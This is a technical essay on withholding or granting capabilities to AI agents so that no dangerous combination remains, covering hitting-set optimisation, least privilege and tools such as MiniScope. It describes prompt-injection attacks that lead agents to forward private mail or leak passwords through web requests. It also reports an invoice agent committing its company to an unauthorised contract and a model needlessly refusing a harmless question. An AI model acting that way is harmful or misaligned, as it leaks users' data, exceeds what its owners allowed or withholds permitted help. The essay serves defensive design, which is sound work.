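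If no task needs more than q capabilities, the sum counts each lost task at most q times, so minimising it loses at most q times as much as necessary. The loss can come close to that limit. Suppose an audit worth 10 needs 20 tools that read records, so q is 20. Each reading tool forms a hazard with a different sending tool, and each sending tool serves a separate task worth 9. Withholding all the reading tools loses only the audit. But the sum is 200 for the reading tools and 180 for the sending tools, so a deployer who minimises it withholds the sending tools and loses 180, which is 18 times as much as necessary.

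The office agent needs S and K to log in to the company's own server, but the same pair lets it log in where it shouldn't. Every safe repair breaks this pair and loses the login task, so a safe office agent can keep at most 25 of the 26 units. In general, every safe repair loses any task whose R(t) contains a whole hazard. A deployer can add up the value of these tasks before looking for a repair. If the total is large, no choice of withheld set will leave the agent very useful.

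### Why the task loss is submodular

Unlike the size of the closure, the task loss has diminishing returns. Withholding another capability adds at most as much loss when a set is already withheld as when only a subset of it is.

To prove this, take two withheld sets A and B, with A contained in B, and a capability c outside B. If A is already withheld, withholding c as well loses the tasks that need c and nothing in A, and if B is already withheld, it loses the tasks that need c and nothing in B. A task that needs nothing in B also needs nothing in A, so every task in the second group is in the first. Since no task has a negative value, the second loss is at most the first.

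### Tools that can replace each other

The proof assumes that each task needs one particular set of capabilities. Suppose instead that an agent has two search tools and can do a task worth 10 with either. Withholding one tool loses nothing, but withholding both loses 10. Withholding the second tool adds more loss than withholding the first, so the loss is no longer submodular.

Koufogiannakis and Young (2008), in *Greedy Δ-Approximation Algorithm for Covering with Arbitrary Constraints and Submodular Cost*, note that the maximum of several variables is submodular and the minimum is not. The same distinction applies to lost tasks. If x(i) is 1 when tool i is withheld and 0 otherwise, the agent loses a task that needs two tools when the maximum of their variables is 1, and loses a task that can be done with either tool only when the minimum is 1.

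In this case, adding up the separate losses underestimates the total loss from a repair. A deployer who tests the search tools one at a time finds that withholding either one loses nothing, concludes that the same is true of withholding both, and loses a task worth 10.

The rules that produce hazards also produce such substitutes. If the shell can download web pages, an agent without W can still do its web research through S. An agent can do a task if the closure of its retained set contains everything the task needs, and a program can check this.

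An integer program can represent substitutes with one variable for each way of doing a task, which equals 1 if that way is blocked. If there are two ways, the program requires the task's own variable to be at least the sum of the two minus 1. An exact solver can handle this, but fast approximation becomes impossible in general, even when no hazard has more than three members. A map-colouring puzzle shows why:

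1. For each country on the map, create three capabilities, one for each of three colours. Together they form a hazard.
2. For each pair of neighbouring countries and each colour, create a task that the agent can do with either country's capability for that colour.

A repair withholds at least one colour in every country. It loses no task exactly when it never withholds the same colour in two neighbouring countries, so a repair with no loss exists exactly when the map can be coloured with three colours. Deciding whether three colours are enough is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed a loss within a finite factor of the minimum would have to find a repair with no loss whenever one exists, so it could exist only if P = NP.

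### Rounding with task loss

Without substitutes, the factor-d guarantee from rounding additive costs carries over. Give each task a variable z(t) that equals 1 if the agent loses the task. The program is then:

- minimise the sum of v(t)·z(t) over all tasks t,
- subject to: for every hazard, the x(i) of its members add up to at least 1,
- and for every task, z(t) ≥ x(i) for each capability i in R(t).

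As before, the deployer solves the relaxation and withholds every capability with x(i) ≥ 1/d, where d is the size of the largest hazard. This hits every hazard. If the agent loses task t, the deployer has withheld some capability i that the task needs, so z(t) ≥ x(i) ≥ 1/d. The value of each lost task is therefore at most d times its contribution to the relaxation's objective, and the total loss is at most d times the minimum, however many capabilities each task needs.

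An auditor can still use prices to prove that a repair has the smallest possible task loss, after dividing each task's value among the capabilities it needs. For the office agent, suppose the whole value of the invoice task goes to P, and the whole value of the emailed report and the server login goes to S. The shares are then W 10, M 9, S 3, P 2, E 1 and K 1. Withholding any set of capabilities loses at least the sum of their shares, because the shares count no task twice. Prices of 1 for {W, M, E}, 2 for {W, P} and 3 for {W, S} are allowed, because the prices of the sets containing each capability add up to no more than its share. These prices total 6, so every repair loses at least 6, and {P, S, E} loses exactly that much.

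In 2009 Satoru Iwata and Kiyohito Nagano studied covering problems with submodular costs in general and showed that rounding and a primal-dual method each achieve a factor of d. Koufogiannakis and Young independently found a simple greedy algorithm with the same factor for any submodular cost that never falls as the deployer withholds more. The algorithm picks a hazard that has not yet been hit and gradually raises the variables of all its members, at rates that make each contribute equally to the rising cost, until one of them reaches 1. Even if the hazards are discovered one at a time and the deployer never restores a withheld capability, the final cost is at most d times that of the best repair for the complete list.

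For pairs, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 means that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed factor below 2 unless P = NP. That limit applies to task loss too, because ordinary costs are the special case in which each task needs one capability. *Submodular Functions* (2010) proves, without assuming P ≠ NP, that an algorithm needs exponentially many queries to guarantee a factor below 2 if it can learn about a submodular cost only by querying the cost of one set at a time. A deployer who learns the loss only from experiments is in a similar position, although the proof uses cost functions more general than task loss.

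#### When hazards are large

The greedy method's guarantee of about ln m doesn't carry over to task loss. In the audit example, each tool hits one hazard, and withholding a single reading tool loses 10, while withholding a single sending tool loses 9. The greedy method therefore picks a sending tool in every round and loses 180 in total, when withholding all the reading tools would lose only 10.

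The general problem is called *red-blue set cover*. Given sets that contain red and blue items, the goal is to choose sets that together include every blue item and as few red ones as possible. Here the sets are capabilities, the blue items are hazards and the red items are tasks. *Approximating Red-Blue Set Cover* (2023) gives an algorithm that, for n capabilities, includes at most about n^(1/3) times the minimum number of red items, ignoring logarithmic terms. It also shows that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor better than about n^(1/4) under the Dense-vs-Random conjecture, which states that it is hard to find an unusually dense part hidden in a random network.

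Robert Carr and colleagues had already proved, assuming only that P ≠ NP, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor that is any fixed power of the logarithm of the number of hazards. Measuring the loss by tasks therefore changes the guarantees little when hazards are small, but a lot when they can have any size.

### Where do the values come from?

One way to measure a tool's usefulness is to remove it and see which tasks fail. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, did this with 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public test suites for agents. They define a tool's necessity for a task as the fall in the agent's probability of success when it loses that tool, given which other tools it has. They could not test every combination, so they ran 512 trials per suite in a sandbox that they reset each time, and trained a model to predict success for any combination.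 They favoured trials that hid most of the tools, because removing one tool at a time gives little information about how an agent performs with only a few.

They then sorted the tasks into about seven roles and chose a set of tools for each. The average role had 9.9 tools, compared with 45.7 under full access. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks with these smaller sets and 79.4% with every tool, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from the worst starting point fell from 100% to 15.9%.

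The predictions were right 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing, but 81.4% of the time when only 20% to 40% of the tools remained, which is closer to what a real repair might leave. Luo and colleagues warn that their simulated tools return a narrower range of results than real ones, so the estimates may be too optimistic. New kinds of task would lower the success rate until someone repeated the analysis. Their measure counts every task equally, so it gives the deployer R(t) but not v(t). The method limits how far an attacker can get rather than hitting every hazard on a list, so a role may still contain a dangerous pair.

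*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) also found that agents often have more tools than they need. On a retail benchmark, agents given an average of about 4.3 of the seven read-only tools succeeded about as often as agents given all seven.

#### Usage logs and rare tasks

Checking logs of past tool calls takes less work than running experiments but is much less reliable. When Luo and colleagues judged necessity by how often agents called a tool, they were right 66.8% of the time with one or two tools missing, and 55.4% with most tools missing. In one example, agents that reported failed software releases used a terminal in 31% of runs to search the release logs. Taking the terminal away made no measurable difference, because the agents read a copy of the logs in cloud storage instead. Taking away the tool for reading cloud storage cut the success rate from 93% to 5%.

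Estimates based on logs also undervalue tools that agents rarely need but that matter a lot when they do. If an agent restores a damaged database about once a year, at random times, a three-month log has a 78% chance of containing no example. If a log of 1,000 tasks contains no restorations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if a restoration is worth 1,000 ordinary tasks, restorations would account for three quarters of the agent's value without appearing in the log.

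A longer log helps only a little, so the deployer should ask the people responsible which rare tasks the agent must be able to do. The program can protect such a task as it does a safeguard, by fixing x(i) = 0 for every capability the task needs, provided that the protected capabilities contain no hazard.

#### What a removal experiment measures

A tool's measured value can depend heavily on what else the agent can see. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that answers business questions from a database. One of its tools translates business terms into database queries, and the agent sees the real names of tables and columns only in these queries. On one group of 135 tasks, removing the translator from an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered its success rate by only 3.2 percentage points, because the model could guess most of the names.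 When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless codes, removing the translator lowered the success rate by 56.8 points.

In both cases the agent did 8.4 points better when it had a read-only lookup of the names in place of the translator. It needed the information but not the translation. The loss from withholding a tool therefore depends on what the deployer provides instead, and an experiment that provides no substitute may greatly overstate it.

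Random variation is another problem. On the same tasks, 19% to 20% of outcomes changed between two runs with identical tools. At that rate, getting the standard error of a comparison down to half a percentage point takes about 8,000 pairs of runs. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, used only 25 software debugging tasks. Removing both a team chat tool and an issue tracker didn't reduce the number of tasks that either of two models solved, and neither tool could have been substituting for the other because both were absent. Removing the tool for reading logs as well reduced the number from nine to six for one model and from nine to five for the other. The results were consistent when they repeated the runs, but a difference of three or four tasks is too small to measure the loss precisely.

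Removing a tool can make an agent more useful. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions that needed no tool. The models answered 98.2% correctly with no tool available, but only 63.5% when they had a related tool that couldn't help. For example, one model with a weather tool refused to name the instrument that measures wind speed, saying it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models were almost unaffected, and a one-sentence instruction recovered most of the lost answers. Where the effect persists, the loss of useful work from withholding the tool is negative, so the deployer should withhold it even if it isn't part of any hazard.

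Before adopting a repair, a deployer can guard against many of these errors by running the agent's tasks with all the withheld tools removed at once. This measures L(X) directly, including the effect of substitutes. If the loss is much larger than the program predicted, some of the withheld tools can probably substitute for each other, and the deployer can add that to the program and solve it again.

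### A limit on risk or a price on it?

So far the deployer has had to hit every hazard, whatever the loss. The deployer could instead give each hazard a penalty and let the program leave it unhit if the penalty is lower than the value of the tasks this would save. The program then minimises the task loss plus the penalties for the unhit hazards.

With a penalty of 2.5 for each of the office agent's five hazards, some of the options are:

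| Withheld set | Hazards left | Sum of costs plus penalties | Task loss plus penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| {K} | 3 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| {P, K} | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| {P, S, K} | 1 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| {P, S, E} | 0 | 10 | 6 |

The safe repair is the best choice when loss is measured by the tasks the agent can no longer do. A deployer who instead adds up a separate loss for each capability would withhold only {P, K}, leaving the agent able to leak mail and run downloaded programs. When the optimization program can trade safety against usefulness, overstating the loss makes the agent less safe as well as less useful.

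Miettinen (2008), in *On the Positive-Negative Partial Set Cover Problem*, shows that the penalty version is about as hard to approximate as the version that must hit every hazard. Adding a separate imaginary capability to each hazard, with a loss equal to the penalty for leaving that hazard unhit, turns the penalty version into the strict one. Each hazard then has at most d + 1 members, so rounding guarantees a factor of d + 1. In the other direction, if every penalty is at least as large as the loss from withholding any one capability, leaving a hazard unhit never reduces the total of losses and penalties, so the penalties have the same effect as a strict requirement.

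Boileau, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing the Margin between Desirable and Undesirable Elements in a Covering Problem*, study a problem that amounts to maximising the number of hazards hit minus the number of tasks lost. If all penalties and task values are equal, the best solutions are the same as for minimising unhit hazards plus lost tasks, because the two totals always add up to the number of hazards. The two objectives have different approximation guarantees, however. Hazards hit minus tasks lost may be close to zero even for the best solution, and no fast algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of its maximum unless P = NP.

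A deployer may instead have a limit, k, on the number of capabilities withheld and want to minimize the total weight of the remaining hazards. The usual greedy method hits at least 63% of the hazard weight that k capabilities can hit. This is a weak safety guarantee, since the method may leave 37% of the weight unhit even when k capabilities could hit everything. *Parameterized Approximation for Minimizing Uncovered Elements and Unsatisfied Constraints* (Kar, Saha and Sahu, 2026) gives an algorithm that bounds the remaining weight itself. For hazards with at most d members, the remaining weight is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, and the running time is polynomial in the length of the list when k, d and ε are fixed. For hazards of any size, no comparable algorithm can guarantee a finite factor under the standard assumption that FPT ≠ W[2], because it would have to leave no weight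 whenever k capabilities are enough to hit everything.

Penalties let a deployer treat a small overpayment differently from a leak of every customer's records. But somebody has to estimate how likely each harm is and how much damage it would do, and the estimates may be little more than guesses. Adding up penalties is reasonable for accidents that happen independently, but not for an attacker, who can switch to whatever hazard remains. If two hazards lead to the same stolen data, they are substitutes for the attacker, like the two search tools, so hitting one of them may not reduce the expected damage at all, while hitting both prevents it.

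A deployer can combine the two approaches by requiring the program to hit every severe hazard and setting a penalty for each mild one it leaves unhit. Suppose the office agent's payment limit is so low that the company would tolerate {W, P}. Hitting the other four hazards still causes a task loss of at least 6, which is the loss from withholding S and E. Withholding P as well adds nothing to this loss, so the deployer should still hit {W, P}, however small its penalty.

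## Can an agent be given just enough to do its task and still hold no dangerous combination?

Hazard removal starts with every capability an agent might hold and takes away as little as possible. Security engineers more often start with an agent that holds nothing and grant only what its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle, called *least privilege*, in 1975.

Companies rarely limited an employee's permissions to what a single task needed, because nobody could reissue them every time the employee started something new. They granted permissions by job role instead. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out which permissions to grant before the agent starts. Luo and colleagues, for example, trained a router that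 assigns each new task to one of their roles from its description alone.

### Neither rule implies the other

A grant can be minimal and still contain a hazard. The office agent needs both S and K to log in to the server, and the pair {S, K} is itself a hazard. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a more common case, in which an inbox assistant called Email-Bot has to read mail from strangers, look through private mail and send replies. With all three abilities, it could follow a stranger's instructions to forward private mail. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, concludes from such combinations that least privilege is not enough for agents.

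A set of capabilities can be free of hazards and still include some that the agent doesn't need. The cheapest repair leaves the office agent with W, M and K. If the agent only answers questions about old mail, it needs only M, and W and K could be dangerous if the list of hazards is incomplete. Meta therefore presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) also discusses both rules and warns that restricting an agent's scope may make it less useful.

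Applying both rules task by task can let the agent do more useful work. With one fixed set of capabilities, the office agent's deployer had to give up tasks worth at least 6 of the 26 units. If the agent instead starts a fresh session for each task and receives only what that task needs, six of the seven tasks are safe under the original list of hazards, and the deployer gives up only the server login task, worth 1 unit. This works only if nothing dangerous passes between sessions, such as a downloaded program that the agent could run once it has a shell.

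### A minimal grant is a hitting set

So far each of the office agent's tasks has needed particular capabilities, but in real services any one of several permissions can often authorise the same operation, such as reading a calendar entry. For each operation in a task, the deployer can list the permissions that authorise it. A grant is sufficient if it includes at least one permission from every list, which makes it a hitting set for those lists. The mathematics is the same as before, except that the deployer now grants the hitting set instead of withholding it.

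Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, compares grants by *footprint*, the set of all operations a grant authorises, including those the task doesn't need. This is better than counting permissions, because one broad permission can authorise more than five narrow ones. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own. Two minimal grants with different footprints are incomparable, since each authorises an operation the other does not.

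### How often is there no single least grant?

Xu checked the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Microsoft's table covers Graph, the interface software uses to reach the company's cloud services, and contains 22,305 bindings between permissions and operations. Google's covers 23,852 operations, which it calls methods. Of the methods with any listed permission, 46.0% accept more than one, and the maximum is 73.

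Xu built tasks by grouping operations on the same kind of resource, then enumerated the minimal hitting sets for each task and compared their footprints:

| Tasks | Number | Share with no unique least grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, on behalf of a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, as an application in its own right | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, on behalf of a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, grouped by resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

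One of the Google tasks is to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, a data analysis service. Two permissions are minimal for it:

| Permission | Methods authorised | Methods that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 | 27 |

The first reaches less, while the second can change less. Xu scored grants on these three counts and on whether they reach any administrative functions. For 28.7% of the incomparable Google pairs, two of the four measures rank the grants in opposite orders. The figure is 23.4% for Graph permissions used on behalf of work users and 15.7% for those used by applications. To settle such cases, a deployer has to decide which risk matters more.

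Microsoft also rates its permissions from 1 to 4 by privilege level, but this usually doesn't help. In the two larger Graph groups, 67.4% and 74.4% of incomparable pairs had equal ratings. In one case, two permissions are each sufficient for the same task and both are rated 4, although one reaches 355 operations and the other reaches 11. The scale is coarse in general, since about 61% of pairs in which one grant plainly contains the other also have equal ratings.

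Xu then asked six frontier models to choose grants. Given only the names of minimal grants, the models chose the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. Showing them the number of operations as well raised this to 79.9%. In a harder test, Xu mixed minimal grants with larger ones for 285 Graph tasks and asked for the grant with the least additional authority. Over 1,708 decisions, the models chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, so they would score almost perfectly on a benchmark that checks only whether the chosen grant is minimal. But they chose the grant with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time, and in 22.1% of decisions another option was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one.

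Xu generated the tasks behind these rates from the published tables, and a deployed agent may meet the ambiguous cases more often or less often. The models also chose from a list of sufficient grants, whereas a real agent has to write its own request and might ask for too little.

None of the four measures accounts for combinations. Two minimal grants may differ in which hazards they complete when added to what the agent already holds, and the deployer has better reason to choose between them on that basis than on a small difference in the number of operations.

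### Computing a grant from the agent's plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses permissions automatically. The system uses the documentation for OAuth, the standard that lets an app act on a user's account without the user's password, to identify which permissions authorise each operation. It then arranges the permissions in a hierarchy, where one permission ranks above another if it authorises everything the other does and more.

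The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan of the operations it intends to perform. MiniScope gives each permission v a variable g(v), equal to 1 if the agent receives it and 0 otherwise, and a weight c(v) based on the number of operations it authorises. It then solves the same kind of integer program as for withholding, which here minimises the total weight of the permissions granted. For each operation in the plan, a constraint requires the g(v) values of the permissions that authorise it to add up to at least 1.

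For permissions the user has already granted, g(v) is fixed at 1. The user approves any new permissions, and a checker outside the model blocks every call the granted permissions don't cover. The checker also holds the user's real credentials, so the agent can't bypass it.

A simpler method, picking the narrowest permission for each operation separately, can grant too much. Suppose a plan needs operations a and b. Permission p authorises a and x, q authorises b and y, and r authorises a, b and z. The simpler method grants p and q, which together authorise four operations, although r alone would suffice and authorises only three. Such failures may be rare in practice. In Xu's simulation of 23,448 Google workflows, a selector that always took the narrowest option for the next step ended with a minimal grant for the whole workflow in at least 98.8% of cases.

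MiniScope's program can also grant too much. If c(v) is the number of operations v authorises, the sum counts an operation twice when two chosen permissions both authorise it. Suppose p authorises a, x and y, q authorises b, x and y, and r authorises all of these plus z. The sum is 6 for p and q together but 5 for r, so the program chooses r and grants z unnecessarily. Using one variable per authorised operation would correct this, just as using one variable per task avoided the same mistake in the program for task loss.

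Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time. When they asked language models to choose the permissions instead, the commercial models from late 2025 matched MiniScope's answer 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models matched it 20% to 34% of the time. They scored the models against MiniScope's answer, so a model that correctly chose p and q in the last example would have been marked wrong.

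They also used the program to audit the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra permissions let it change and delete mail, although the interface described it as read-only.

MiniScope's security depends on the user, because the plan comes from an agent that may already be following an attacker's instructions. If an email tells the agent to delete messages, deletion becomes part of the plan, and MiniScope computes the smallest set of permissions that allows it. The user then has to notice that the permission request is odd. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on how cautious the user was. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent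 Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably legitimate, but a user who approves nearly every prompt may not look closely at a malicious one.

MiniScope also has no list of hazards. For Email-Bot, it would identify reading and sending as necessary and prompt the user to approve both.

### Showing a tool only when it is needed and authorised

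Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose deciding again at every step. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, lets the agent see and call a risky tool only if it meets two conditions:

1. The tool is the next step on the best path from the current state to the goal.
2. Every approval the tool requires is already on record, from a source that an attacker can't write to.

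The method picks the path with the lowest total of steps plus a penalty for risky tools. If the next tool on that path still needs an approval, the method shows the agent a tool that can obtain it, such as one that confirms the recipient of an email. If no such tool exists, the method withholds the risky tool and asks for outside help. An agent that only has to summarise an email is therefore never shown the tool for sending one.

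Iyer and Babu tested this on 80 invented office tasks in which a risky tool looked useful before the agent had approval to use it. Each task had three versions of a malicious instruction hidden in an email or file, which made 240 trials. The test agent was a simple program that obeyed the instruction whenever the targeted tool was visible:

| Tools the agent could see | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
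| all 100 | 100% |
| those it could run in the current state | 75% |
| the next on the shortest path, ignoring risk | 25% |
| the next on the best path, with approval | 0% |

At the recommended penalty, the agent still completed every task. Successful attacks fell from 25% to 0% for each of seven commercial and open models. The rates were identical because Iyer and Babu built the test so that the shortest path used a risky tool in exactly 20 of the 80 tasks, and the attack succeeded against every model in those 20. The experiment confirms that an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, but gives little evidence of how often real tasks contain such shortcuts. When the attacker could forge the approvals, the attack success rate returned to 25%.

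The method rates the risk of each tool separately, and Iyer and Babu acknowledge that this misses tools that are dangerous only in combination. In one of their tasks, the agent searches a mailbox, reads an email, drafts a reply and then receives the tool for sending it. By then it has read a stranger's text and private mail, and it can send messages out. Hiding the reading tool before the sending tool appears wouldn't help, because the mail would still be in the agent's context. A deployer checking for hazards therefore has to count every tool the agent has held during the session.

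It is hard to say whether MiniScope or Risk-Aware Causal Gating works better, since each was tested on tasks its own developers made. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed criteria for evaluating such systems, and suggests measuring wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

### Requiring both at once

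A grant that satisfies both rules must include at least one permission for every operation and leave out at least one member of every hazard. MiniScope's program can express this with just one more kind of constraint. For every hazard h, the values g(v) of its members must add up to at most |h| − 1, where |h| is the number of members.

Each permission is a logical variable that is true if the agent receives it. An operation that a, b or c can authorise becomes the clause "a or b or c". A hazard {a, b, c} becomes the clause "not a or not b or not c". Every clause thus has either no negated variables or only negated variables. A safe and sufficient grant exists exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

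E. Mark Gold showed in 1978 that this restricted form of satisfiability is still NP-hard. Darmann and Döcker (2016), in *Monotone 3-Sat-4 is NP-complete*, restate the rule that proves it. Take a mixed clause, such as "a or b or not c". Add a new variable u and replace the clause with two others:

- "a or b or u"
- "not c or not u"

If u is false, the first new clause requires a or b. If u is true, the second requires c to be false. Either way, the original clause holds. Conversely, any solution to the original clause also satisfies the new pair if u is set to false when a or b is true, and to true otherwise. Repeating this removes every mixed clause, so any satisfiability problem can be turned into a question about permissions. A proposed grant is also quick to check, so the permissions question is NP-complete.

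When the only aim was to hit every hazard, the deployer could always withhold everything, and the hard part was withholding as little as possible. Now that the agent must also be able to do its task, it can be hard to find out whether any valid grant exists. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a grant within any given factor of the smallest.

How hard a case is depends on the lengths of the lists:

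- If every operation has only one possible permission, the grant is forced, and the deployer only has to check it for hazards.
- If no operation has more than two options and no hazard has more than two members, every clause has at most two variables, and a fast algorithm for such formulas finds a grant or shows that there is none.
- If either limit rises to three, the problem is NP-complete. The map-colouring puzzle in the previous section was a case with two options per operation and three members per hazard.

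Longer lists can also make the problem easy, if they overlap little. Suppose every operation has at least three options, every hazard has at least three members, and no permission appears on more than three of these lists in total. The deployer can then choose a different permission from each list, granting those chosen for operations and withholding those chosen for hazards. This enables every operation and prevents every hazard. Darmann and Döcker credit this result to Craig Tovey, for lists of exactly three. They prove that the problem becomes NP-complete if a permission may appear on four lists. Döcker (2019) later showed, in *Monotone 3-Sat-(2,2) is NP-complete*, that it remains NP-complete even if each permission is an option for exactly two operations and a member of exactly two hazards. Unsolvable cases of this kind aren't easy to find, and the one Döcker constructed corresponds to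 198 permissions, 132 operations and 132 hazards.

Access control researchers have for years studied a similar problem, called *user authorization query*, in which a user needs a set of roles that supplies every permission for a task, adds few others and contains no forbidden combination of roles. *Towards Better Understanding of User Authorization Query Problem via Multi-variable Complexity Analysis* (Crampton, Gutin and Majumdar, 2021) shows that if no combinations are forbidden, a program can activate every role that carries only permissions the task needs, then search only among the rest. This shortcut fails when some combinations are dangerous, because a role with no surplus permissions can still complete one of them.

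For a single agent, the problem is often small enough for an exact solver. For example, none of MiniScope's ten services has more than 84 permissions. If the hazards come from rules, the solver can find them as it goes, as in the implicit hitting set method. It can then stop as soon as no grant satisfies the constraints found so far.

### What to change when no grant works

Suppose an agent has to read a calendar, a contact list and some invoices to prepare a monthly report. The service offers three permissions:

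| Permission | Lets the agent read | Also allows |
|---|---|---|
| A | calendar, contacts | sending email |
| B | contacts, invoices | reading stored passwords |
| C | calendar, invoices | running shell commands |

No single permission covers all three sources, so the agent needs at least two. But A and B let it email passwords out, B and C let it log in to other systems, and A and C let it email out files that it reads through the shell. Any set of permissions that is enough for the task is therefore unsafe, even though the report requires none of these three abilities.

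Email-Bot, by contrast, fails because its task itself requires a dangerous combination. A designer can tell the two cases apart by computing the closure of the operations the task needs, excluding any others the permissions allow. If that closure contains no harm, as with the monthly report, finer permissions can solve the problem. For the report, A and a new permission only to read invoices would be enough.

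Only the service's owner can add such a permission. Xu points out that the owner could in principle always add one smaller than two competing grants, because both grants authorise the whole task and so a permission for just the operations they share would too. A deployer who can't wait for the owner could put a checker between the agent and the service. The checker would hold A and B itself and forward only the three kinds of reading. MiniScope's checker checks whole permissions, but Zhu and colleagues describe restricting it to single operations as a possible extension.

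The designer can also relax a requirement. The monthly report has six requirements, one for each source and one for each dangerous pair, and giving up any one of them makes a grant possible. Without the contact list, for example, C is enough. The designer can use the value of lost tasks, discussed in the previous section, to find the requirement that can be given up with the least loss.

If a task requires operations that are dangerous together, as Email-Bot's does, finer permissions for them can't help, so the designer has to change how the agent works. Meta suggests letting Email-Bot read mail only from trusted senders, or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The designer can also divide the work into sessions that each start with an empty context. Within one session, an agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability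 to communicate outside before it gains access to internal systems.

Splitting the work between two agents helps only if one can't steer the other. Parisel treats any direct channel between agents as two-way, even if one agent only assigns tasks, because the returned results can carry an attacker's instructions. Under this assumption, if one agent reads strangers' mail and reports to another that can read private mail and send replies, the two still hold every capability the attack needs.

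## What does the guarantee cover when some dangerous combinations are unknown?

Withholding a hitting set guarantees that the agent never has every capability in a listed dangerous combination. An unlisted combination remains possible exactly when none of its capabilities happens to be withheld. The deployer gets no warning when this happens, because the withheld set is checked against the same list used to choose it.

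Such gaps can cause harm even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent is allowed to pay this vendor, and the amount is within its limit, so it tries to renew the subscription to keep its work going. Each step is within the agent's permissions, but together they commit the company to a contract that nobody authorised.

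### One missing hazard

The optimal repair for the office agent withholds {P, S, E} and leaves {W, M, K}. The original list treats W only as a way to bring information in. But requesting a web page can also send information out, because the address can contain data that the site's owner receives. An agent with W and K can therefore leak a password without using email. {W, K} is thus a hazard, and the repair fails because it leaves the agent with both.

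This is an easy mistake to make. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that any tool that can make a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image. Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model*, which documents a program that launches and coordinates coding agents, classifies web fetching as both a source of untrusted content and a way to send data out.

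Once the deployer lists {W, K}, two repairs tie for the lowest sum of costs, but one loses much less work:

| Withheld set | Sum of costs | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| {P, S, E, K} | 12 | 7 |
| {W, K} | 12 | 12 |

However, adding only the hazard that somebody noticed doesn't address its cause. If W can send out passwords, it can also send out mail, so {W, M} is a hazard too, and withholding {P, S, E, K} leaves the agent with only those two capabilities. With both new hazards on the list, {W, K} is the best repair by either measure, with a loss of 12. If the deployer had instead added the rule "W → data can leave" and recomputed the hazards, they would have found both hazards at once.

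### Why the cheapest repair leaves no margin

A minimum-cost repair withholds a capability only to break a listed hazard, so it breaks unlisted hazards only by chance. If the deployer withholds three of 20 tools, the agent keeps both tools in 136 of the 190 possible pairs, so an unlisted hazard made up of a random pair would remain possible 72% of the time. For a random triple, the figure is 60%.

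The real odds may be worse, because the program tends to keep valuable capabilities, which are often powerful. For the office agent, the repair that sacrifices the least value keeps web access and mail, the agent's two most valuable capabilities.

Optimisation also tends to select repairs that leave unlisted hazards unbroken. The solver picks the repair with the lowest total weight that breaks every listed hazard, and breaking an unlisted one as well can require more weight. {P, S, E} appeared to solve the office agent's problem with a total weight of 10, but every repair that also breaks {W, K} has a weight of at least 12.

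A deployer can add some margin by withholding two members of every hazard that has at least three. This protects against a hazard listed with one member too many, such as {W, M, E} when W and M are already enough. At most one of the two withheld members is superfluous, so withholding the other still breaks the real hazard. For the original list, this raises the smallest task loss from 6 to 15, which the deployer gets by withholding {P, S, M, E}. But the agent then keeps W and K, so the margin doesn't protect against the missing hazard {W, K}.

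#### Protection against every possible hazard

If the deployer knows only that every hazard has exactly t members, the agent is guaranteed to be safe, whichever sets of that size are dangerous, if and only if it keeps at most t − 1 capabilities. This is because a set that small cannot contain a hazard, while any larger set contains at least one group of t capabilities that might be one.

If any pair of capabilities might be dangerous, the agent can keep only one. Even if a hazard takes four capabilities, but any four might create one, an agent with 20 has to give up 17. A useful agent therefore depends on somebody's judgement that most combinations are harmless.

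Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, note that the problem is NP-hard and that a system's dangerous chains may be infinite in number and impossible to enumerate fully at design time. There can be infinitely many chains because an agent can repeat steps, but a finite number of capabilities can form only finitely many sets. Twenty capabilities allow at most 184,756 minimal hazards, which is still far too many for people to consider one by one.

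### A list with a single entry

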